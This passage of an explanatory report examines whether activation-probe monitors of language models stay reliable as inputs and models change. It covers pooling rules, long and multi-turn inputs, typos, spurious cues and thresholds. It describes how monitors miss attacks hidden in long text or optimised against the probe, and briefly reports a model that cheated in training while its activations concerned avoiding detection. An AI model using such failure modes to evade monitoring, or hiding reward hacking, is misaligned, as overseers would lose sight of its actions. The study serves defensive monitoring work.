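# Whether internal-activation monitors stay valid as models and inputs change

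## What is an activation monitor, and what does it mean for one to stay valid?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model. It takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each word, and raises an alarm when they resemble those that accompany a behaviour of concern, such as lying or helping with a cyberattack. Developers train the monitor once, on one version of the model and one set of examples. It then stays the same while users send text unlike those examples and engineers compress, retrain and eventually replace the model. Whether operators can still rely on its alarms depends on how the monitor works and what has changed.

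### From text to activations

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it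 to the text and starts again.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A 1,000-token conversation in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 of them.

The individual numbers in such a vector have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So if a property of the text shows up in the activations, it tends to show up as a direction (a weighted combination of many entries) that is specific to one set of weights. Much of the trouble with monitoring updated models comes from this dependence on the weights.

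Most monitors use the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes software for running probes on live traffic, calls it the standard probing site, but this choice is more a convention than a proven optimum. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on test sets from the chemical domain, probes on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP parts beat residual-stream probes by 7 to 12% on a log-scaled measure of ranking quality.

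### Building a linear probe

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe with a threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes to study image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

Building an activation monitor starts with labelled examples, some that show the property and some that do not. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment, violence and similar categories. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used training messages written by GPT-4o, in which much or little was at stake. Positive examples of the worst behaviours are scarce, but a probe can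 learn something from very few. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples for spam and honesty detection. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples gave better results on average than using a balanced set. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model.

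The next step is to run the model on every example and record the activations at a chosen layer. There is no theory for choosing the layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means trying candidate layers on held-out portions of the training data. A text yields one vector per token, so the designer also has to pick one token (often the last) or pool the vectors from all of them. This choice matters a good deal on long inputs.

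Write φ(x) for the recorded activation of an input x. The probe consists of a weight vector w, as long as φ(x), and a single number b called the bias. Its score is

s(x) = w·φ(x) + b,

which means: multiply each entry of the activation by its weight, add up the products, add b. Logistic regression finds w and b. It turns each score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and charges a penalty of −log σ(s) for a positive example and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a negative one. Training adjusts w and b until the total penalty is as small as possible. Alain and Bengio note that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space and the score measures how far along it an input lies.

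The designer sets a threshold τ, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score s(x) exceeds it. The choice of τ depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and missed detections on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on alarms for harmless requests. Another common method is to choose the threshold that flags a set fraction of ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated some of Anthropic's text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and one can set a probe's threshold the same way.

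In use, the probe scores each new input with the same w, b and τ. Khatri describes two ways of connecting it to a running model. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can abort a response before the next token. An asynchronous probe works from a queue outside the generation path, where it adds no delay but can only observe. In practice, an inline probe's abort may come slightly late. With vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, the model usually generates at least one more token after the one that triggered the probe.

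### Other readers of activations

An attention probe learns how heavily to weigh each token. Tyagi and Heimersheim write its score as softmax(Aq)ᵀAv, where A is the matrix of activations with one row per token, the learned vector q sets the weights, and the learned vector v gives the per-token scores. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary (64 out of roughly half a million in Tillman and Mossing's case). A linear classifier then takes those features as input. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses this method to estimate, token by token, whether a model is gaming its reward. Detectors of unusual activations need no examples of bad behaviour, because they model activations from ordinary use and flag any that are far from them. A newer method, described in Anthropic's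 *Natural language autoencoders*, translates activations into readable sentences.

All of these have their own fitted parameters and take their input from one specific model. The points below about linear probes also apply to them, though the math is less simple.

### Why read activations at all?

The plainest reason to use an activation monitor is cost. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds only a small calculation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second, similarly capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the system. Their best probes performed comparably to classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes are about a million times cheaper than medium-sized language-model monitors.

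The other reason is that activations may reveal something the text does not, and there is some evidence for this. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), attention probes on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS predicted the final answer to general-knowledge questions much earlier than a monitor that read the written reasoning. The models kept producing reasoning after the probes could decode their answer. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the gap largely closed, with both methods starting near chance and improving at similar rates. Anthropic reports a more striking case, in which Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task and its translated activations concerned how to avoid detection.

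Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a limit on what activation monitors can add. With the weights fixed, an activation A is a deterministic function of the text O that went into the model, A = f(O). Once O is known, A adds no information about any outcome Y, so I(Y; A | O) = 0. An ideal reader of the complete text could therefore do anything that a probe can do. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reaches the compatible result that the gap between the best possible activation monitor and the best possible monitor of written reasoning depends on how much relevant information the activations hold beyond that text. This quantity is zero if the text monitor has the whole input and output of a fixed model, but it can be positive if the monitor's copy is missing something, such as a hidden system prompt.

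Real text monitors are not ideal readers, however, and a probe offers them access to information that they would struggle to extract from the text. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person who needs to recognize the lion and run cannot use it.

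The benefit of this easier access varies by task. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for flattery and undue agreement with a classifier that used only word frequencies. The word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probe on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. AUC, defined below, measures ranking, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao found a larger benefit on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, where adding activations to a word-based classifier raised the share of true cases caught from 38% to 64% at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions try to hijack an AI agent, activations did not improve on a stronger text baseline. When a classifier that sees only the wording does nearly as well as the probe, we have reason to suspect that the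 probe has learned the wording, which changes from one set of users to another.

### What can change around a frozen probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, writes φ_M(x) for the activation that model M produces for input x, and h for a probe trained on such activations and then frozen. The alarm depends on h(φ_M(x)), and the probe's designer holds only h fixed. A frozen probe is valid if h(φ_M(x)) meets its required error rates on the inputs and model it now serves. Validity therefore depends on the model and the inputs as well as the probe, and a test result from last year's model or last year's users is evidence about a different combination of the three.

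The inputs x can change while the model stays the same. For example, a probe trained on short prompts may be applied to long documents or conversations of many turns. A given input still produces the same activation, but the distribution of activations is different, and w may have been fitted to a pattern that held only in the old distribution. Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs failed in this way when inputs changed from short to long.

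The model can also change, so the same sentence yields a different vector. Engineers may store the weights with fewer bits, train the model further, or replace it with a successor. Duan restricts the definition to updates that keep the architecture, so that layer 16 before the update corresponds to layer 16 after it. A successor of a different size may lack this correspondence, and if its vectors have a different length, the product w·φ(x) is undefined. φ can also change while the weights stay the same. Khatri describes how vLLM, for models of the Llama family, postpones one of the additions that make up the residual stream, so a naive recording at that point captures only the MLP output. The probe would then receive the wrong vector, but no error message would appear because the vector has the right length.

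Finally, a person or a training process can optimise the inputs or the model against h. An attacker may search for phrasings that score low, or a developer may reward the model for a low score during training. Unlike ordinary drift, these changes are selected to lower the score. Suppose an activation with d dimensions moves a distance r. In a random direction, the score typically changes by about |w|r/√d, where |w| is the length of w. Directly against w, the score falls by the full |w|r, which is a hundred times as much when d is 10,000. Real drift is not random either, so this factor is only an illustration, but it explains why a probe can pass every test on ordinary data and still fail quickly under optimisation.

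### Ranking and the operating point

There are two things to measure after any such change. The first is ranking, or whether harmful cases still score higher than harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUC, also called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The second is the operating point, or the error rates at the threshold in use. Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

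This example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless inputs and mean 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and 75% recall. Now suppose an update adds the same vector δ to every activation. The new score is w·(φ(x) + δ) + b, which is the old score plus the constant w·δ.

| What happens to the scores | AUC | False positive rate | Recall |
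|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| All rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9% | 95% |
| All fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.921 | 1% | 37% |

A constant shift doesn't change the AUC, because the differences between scores stay the same. But on a million harmless requests, an upward shift of 1 raises false alarms from about 10,000 to about 92,000. The downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. False alarms almost disappear, but the monitor misses nearly two thirds of the harmful cases instead of a quarter.

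Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores easily fixes both of these faults, once someone notices them. That doesn't work in the last row, because the two groups have moved closer together. Any threshold that holds false positives at 1% will catch only 37% of the harmful cases there, and an operator who tracked only the alarm rate on harmless traffic would not notice the problem. When a published figure gives "recall at 1% false positives" after an update, it often means that the evaluators chose a new threshold to hit 1% on the new data. In the second and third rows that figure would still be 75%, although the deployed monitor, with its old threshold, would perform quite differently.

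In practice, a monitor with a high AUC can still miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false positives. The best language-model monitor detected 55%. On AgentDojo, Gao tested a monitor with an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts. At a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao calls this evidence insufficient because the test required at least 40 such cases, though two more could hardly have changed the result. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant for at most 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate as high as 18.7% less than once in 500 tries. The model, probe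 and benchmark were the same throughout; only the tasks differed between the data used to set the threshold and the data used to test it. AUC and recall at a given threshold can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run on another dataset, changing the training objective lowered Gao's AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall at the 10% threshold from 78% to 81%.

A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per task. If a monitor checks an agent's task at ten points and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A rate that looks tolerable per check can therefore be too high to be usable per task. If users begin to set longer tasks with more checks, the per-task rate rises even though the probe hasn't changed.

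Setting a threshold with confidence can take hundreds of harmless cases. If the designer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds a budget α is at most (1 − α)^m. Gao calculates that bringing this probability down to 5% takes 59 harmless cases for a budget of 5%. By the same formula, a budget of 1% takes 299. Measuring recall requires harmful cases as well. The guarantee on the false positive rate holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, so after a change in the inputs or the model, the designer needs a full new set of scores from harmless cases.

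## Do monitors still work on longer, multi-turn or untidy inputs?

Users can give a monitor inputs unlike its training data by pasting in a code repository, continuing one conversation all afternoon, or typing carelessly. In these cases, any loss of accuracy comes from the inputs, apart from small numerical noise in serving.

Kramár and colleagues tested several such shifts at once, and Google drew on the results for the probes it runs on Gemini. The researchers' probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble questions from defenders and students and, to some extent, ordinary coding.

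### Short training prompts, shifted tests

The training data consisted of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Every test set differed from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds. Even the short harmless test prompts were all coding questions, which the validation set did not include. The long harmless prompts were real coding queries surrounded by public code, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks placed a harmful request within a similar amount of code. Testing also covered conversations that turned malicious over several turns, harmless conversations about security, and two sets of adversarial prompts.

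For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They set its threshold using a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The results below therefore measure each selected probe's performance at a threshold fixed before the test.

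Picking the best of 100 random starting points lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003, whereas replacing the simplest design with the best one lowered it by 0.039. The designs differed mostly in how they combined the scores of many tokens.

### Why averaging hides a short attack

Write x₁ to xₙ for the activations of a prompt with n tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe averages their scores:

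s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

This probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. It misses more long attacks because it averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a harmful request and score +4, while the other 99,900 score −1. The average is (400 − 99,900)/100,000 = −0.995, compared with −1 for a completely harmless prompt. The harmful request still stands out in the individual token scores, but the averages differ by only 0.005, far less than the normal variation between prompts.

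An attention probe can in principle avoid this by giving the harmful tokens more weight. In the Gemini version, a small two-layer network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. Each of several heads, indexed by h, then computes a weighted average, and the probe adds them up:

s = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Each head has its own q and v. This probe still missed 87.88% of long attacks.

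The same example suggests a reason. If a single head gives each harmful token k times the weight of a harmless one, the score rises above zero when the harmful tokens hold more than a fifth of the total weight. With 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, k must exceed 2.25. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens it must exceed about 250, and in a prompt of a million, about 2,500. A probe trained only on short prompts can fit its training data well with a k that is far too small for long ones.

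Training on long prompts corrects this. An attention probe trained with long examples included missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so the design could do the task. But this training required 22 times the resources. If each activation has 5,000 entries of two bytes, the activations for a single million-token prompt take up 10 gigabytes, and the full set of long examples did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerators. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

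### Why taking the maximum raises false alarms

Their first alternative, MultiMax, replaces each head's average with its highest token score:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding harmless text can't lower this score. In the example above, the maximum is +4 whether the harmful request sits among 900 other tokens or 900,000.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, just as it does with repeated checks of one task. Suppose a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and that tokens are independent. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. Over 900,000 tokens, it is 99.99%. To get back to 1%, the chance per token would have to fall to roughly 1 in 90 million. Real tokens aren't independent, since neighbouring ones share most of their context and their errors cluster, so the true chance of at least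 one false alarm would be lower than calculated here.

When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and switched to the maximum only when using it, the probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts. Training with the maximum from the start reduced the false alarm rate to 7.76%. A version of that probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the harmless prompts.

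The design they selected for further work is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For one head and the window ending at token t,

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t,

and the score is s = maxₜ v̄ₜ. Here vⱼ = v·yⱼ is the token's score and αⱼ its attention weight. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used the maximum of rolling means with plain linear probes. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, although it had trained on short data only.

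The window helps because a harmful request usually produces a run of suspicious tokens, while many false alarms come from a single one. With equal weights, one token at +4 among nine at −1 averages −0.5, which is still below zero, while ten in a row at +4 average +4. The length of the window matters too. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied linear probes as a low-compute first stage before a larger classifier. The Gemini tests include their older pooling rule, a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the running value. After a long stretch of −1, a single +4 pushes that average to +1.5. Earlier tokens lose weight so quickly that the average's maximum behaves much like the maximum over single tokens, and this probe flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts.

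| Probe or classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, switched to maximum for use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
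| MultiMax, trained with maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

Most of this would not show in a single summary number. The ordinary attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks, yet its weighted test error was 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its error was this low because the weights favoured probes that rarely raise false alarms on ordinary users. The miss rates also depend on those weights. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected design missed 9.96% of long attacks rather than 3.03%.

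Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, the search tried about 2,500 designs. The ones they kept also took maxima over tokens, and the final one missed 4.76% of long attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. This is slightly weaker evidence of generalisation, because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates. But on public datasets where the training and test data matched, ordinary attention probes were among the best. The best pooling rule therefore depends on how the designer expects inputs to differ from the training data.

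### Conversations of many turns

Even after the problem with long inputs was fixed, probes still missed many multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, and the attention probe with long training data missed 29.34%. These poor results are not surprising, since the training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks. The two probes in the table that caught nearly all of these attacks also flagged most harmless security conversations, so they could barely tell the two apart. The rates for harmless conversations are rough, because they are all multiples of 1/61, which implies a test set of just 61 conversations.

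*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless conversations are hard to separate in the activations of early turns and become easier to separate as an attack progresses. Removing the conversation history generally made separation worse. A monitor therefore has less information to work with if it receives only the latest message or must intervene early.

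A probe can instead carry information forward from turn to turn. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, a Reflection AI model that works as an agent and calls software tools. Their probe is a small recurrent network that updates a state of 128 numbers at every token, so each score depends on what came before. Unlike the Gemini probes, it was trained on long sessions, with a median of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000.

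The labels were also finer: a language model divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately. In a matched comparison, the same network trained with one label per session was slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm, but poor at finding where the harm occurred. On a version of the AUC limited to false positive rates below 10%, it scored 0.641 for harmful requests, against 0.900 with chunk labels. Finding the location matters if an alarm is supposed to stop one action and let the rest of the session continue.

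With thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions. An attention probe with the same training data caught 88.4%, and Kimi K3, a large language model that classified the text, caught 72.7%. But the recurrent probe's alarms often came late. Of the 2,828 sessions with harmful content, the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, after it in 795 and before it in 279, and there was no alarm in the other 168.

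Every method that Alfano and colleagues tested became less accurate as more text preceded the chunk. The size of the effect is uncertain, because only 29 of the test sessions reached 128,000 preceding tokens and late chunks differed from early ones in content as well as position. Training on long sessions also did not carry over fully to short prompts. At the same thresholds, the probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests inside agent sessions but 78.7% of isolated harmful requests from a public benchmark.

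The false positive rate also changed, rising for some data sources and falling for others. Alfano and colleagues measured this by keeping the 5% thresholds fixed and counting how many harmless sessions the probe flagged from each source.

| Source of harmless sessions | Flagged at thresholds meant for 5% |
|---|---|
| Public coding sessions, up to 1.02 million tokens | 0.56% |
| Synthetic sessions | 2.48% |
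| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Handshake (data vendor) | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan (security firm) | 19.30% |

The last figure has a standard error of 8.57 points, but the range is wide even without that figure. The coding sessions were the longest and had the fewest alarms, so length alone does not determine the alarm rate. The subject of a session can affect the rate more than the number of chances for error does. An operator who knew only the 5% target would have had little idea of the actual alarm rate.

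### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Probes and language models make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed fewer adversarial prompts than Gemini 2.5 Flash in one of the two sets (2.41% versus 8.74%) but more in the other (42.46% versus 20.65%).

A cascade runs the probe first and uses the language model only in doubtful cases. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is at or below a threshold τ₁, and raises an alarm if the score is at or above a higher threshold τ₂. The language model classifies prompts that score between the two. Widening this middle band sends more prompts to the language model, which uses more compute.

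The best cascade in the Gemini tests had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report in their main results that it passed 8% of prompts to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3%. A cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending too many prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash began to override correct decisions by the probe. The confidence intervals were wide and overlapped for most of the cascades, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

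A cascade can only correct mistakes on inputs whose scores fall in the middle band. In the averaging example, the harmful prompt scores −0.995 and a harmless one scores −1. Any τ₁ low enough to send the harmful prompt to the language model would also send a large share of harmless traffic. The first stage therefore still needs a pooling rule that suits the inputs.

The second stage also has trouble with long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest language model in the Gemini tests, missed 55.41% of long attacks. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that three newer models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times as often when these followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

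### Typos and other surface changes

Small changes that a human reader would hardly notice can also make some probes less accurate. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes for whether a statement is true lost accuracy under superficial changes in presentation, across several model families and datasets.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how typing errors change activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B by replacing single letters in prompts with neighbours on the keyboard. At the token with the typo, the activation kept about the same length but turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. Turning a vector by an angle θ moves its tip by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so these turns moved the activation by 73% to 94% of its length. For comparison, the final activations of two different prompts in Llama were 34.6° apart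 on average.

A typo's effect on the activations fades quickly. About ten tokens later, the change in angle was below 15% of its original size. In Llama's last layer, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the final activation by 4.7°, while replacing a closing question mark with a full stop turned it by 7.9°.

Many probes take their input from the last token of the user's message. David and colleagues trained a linear probe there to separate malicious from harmless messages, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. They then added an average of 3.3 typos, capitalization errors or punctuation changes to each test message, mostly near the end. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

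The evaluators had already reset the threshold to hold false positives at 1%, so recalibration cannot recover those 12 points. The median malicious message kept almost the same score, but in the worst-affected 5%, the probe's estimated probability of malice dropped by 0.49 or more. A more flexible classifier at the same token lost 12.5 points, so the weakness came from the token's position rather than from the probe being linear.

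Probes that combine many positions were much less affected by these errors, but the pooling rule mattered again when the errors were spread out. In a stress test, David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, far more than most people make.

| Probe | Recall lost, a few errors near the end | Recall lost, every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
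| Small network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

An average over the whole message dilutes a few bad tokens, just as it diluted a short attack in a long prompt. When half the words are wrong, it cannot give the clean ones more weight. The heavy typos also sometimes changed the model's replies, so part of that loss may reflect a real change in how the model processed the message. With the lighter errors, a language-model judge rated the models' interpretation of the request as unchanged in at least 96% of pairs.

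David and colleagues tested two remedies that keep the simple one-token probe. The first adds random typing errors to the training data, which raised recall on the messages with errors from 85.4% to 93.8%. The second relies on the fact that the disturbance fades. The system appends a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, takes the activation at its end, and discards the added text before the model answers. Servers already keep the intermediate results for the earlier text in memory, so only the 30 new tokens need processing. This added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

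With the extra text, recall was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with errors. Both remedies involve training a new probe, so neither fixes one that is already frozen. David and colleagues tested the probes on only one layer of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and did not base their mix of errors on measurements of real users.

Typos were also a smaller problem in this study than unfamiliar datasets. When David and colleagues left one of the 29 datasets out of the training data and tested on it, the average AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design, even without typos. The extra text helped only a little, raising the linear probe's recall at 1% false positives from 38.9% to 47.2% on the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages. On one collection of harmless multi-turn conversations with software tools, all five designs raised false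 alarms on more than 97% of the examples at their standard threshold. David and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned a mixture of the user's intent and surface features specific to each dataset.

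## Do monitors detect the behaviour itself or cues that accompany it?

David and colleagues' probes had partly learned surface features of their datasets, and nothing in the training procedure prevents this. Logistic regression lowers its loss by using any feature that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and a text's topic, wording, layout or author may separate them as well as the behaviour does. A feature that accompanies the behaviour in the training data without being part of it is a spurious cue. A probe that depends on a spurious cue keeps its high score only while the cue and the behaviour occur together.

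### A two-number example

Suppose a developer wants to detect harmful messages, and each activation has two entries. The first is +3 if the message is an instruction and −3 if it is a question. The second is +1 if the message is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. In the training data, every harmful message happens to be an instruction and every harmless one a question, so the only activations are (3, 1) and (−3, −1).

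Training starts from w = (0, 0), and each step adds some multiple of the training activations, so the weights stay proportional to (3, 1). Apart from an overall scale, the score is 3 times the first entry plus the second, so the cue contributes ±9 and the harm ±1. A feature that is three times as strong has nine times the influence on the score because its activation and its weight are both three times as large.

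| Message | In the training data? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a guide to breaking into a house" | Yes | (3, 1) | +10 |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | Yes | (−3, −1) | −10 |
| "Write a guide to baking bread" | No | (3, −1) | +8 |
| "How do I get past my neighbour's alarm tonight?" | No | (−3, 1) | −8 |

The monitor's AUC is 1 on data like the training set, but falls to 0.75 if all four kinds of message are equally common in use. At a threshold of 0, it then does no better than chance, catching half of the harmful messages and flagging half of the harmless ones. Testing on held-out original data would not reveal the problem, because the last two kinds of message never occur in that data. Training on all four kinds in equal numbers would fix it, since the best weight for the first entry is then zero.

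### Phrasing, trigger words and layout

Probes for malicious prompts can fail in a similar way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. On AdvBench, a collection of malicious prompts not used in training, they detected between 12% and 43% of the prompts after training on one malicious collection, and between 0.4% and 15% after training on another.

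To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. After GPT-4o rephrased the sentences, probes on three models classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also responded to vocabulary, with a false positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

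The test with replaced content is the most convincing of these, because the phrasing alone triggered an alarm. The rephrasing test is weaker because a probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would also pass it, and these probes did classify most unfamiliar attacks as harmless.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing, but their design can't establish that, because the malicious prompts came from one source and the harmless prompts from another. The easiest way for a probe to separate them is to recognise the source.

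*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets instead of two and found a smaller version of the same problem. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC was 0.912. On three other models, the gap was between 0.08 and 0.165. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their examples correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

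Fomin removed the 16 directions that most strongly identify the dataset, and overall accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that these directions also carry information about harm. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. Deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUC, so Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

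Layout can be as strong a cue as wording. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to show whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Such probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Devbunova trained one on Llama-3.1-8B with the two groups matched for length, and had another model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect on its classifications.

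Devbunova then trained a probe on both contexts in both layouts, as in the four-row table above, and the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. This probe no longer depended on layout alone. However, the training and test examples came from the same four collections, one of which was written by a language model, so the probe may still have learned to recognise the source of each example.

### Who wrote the examples

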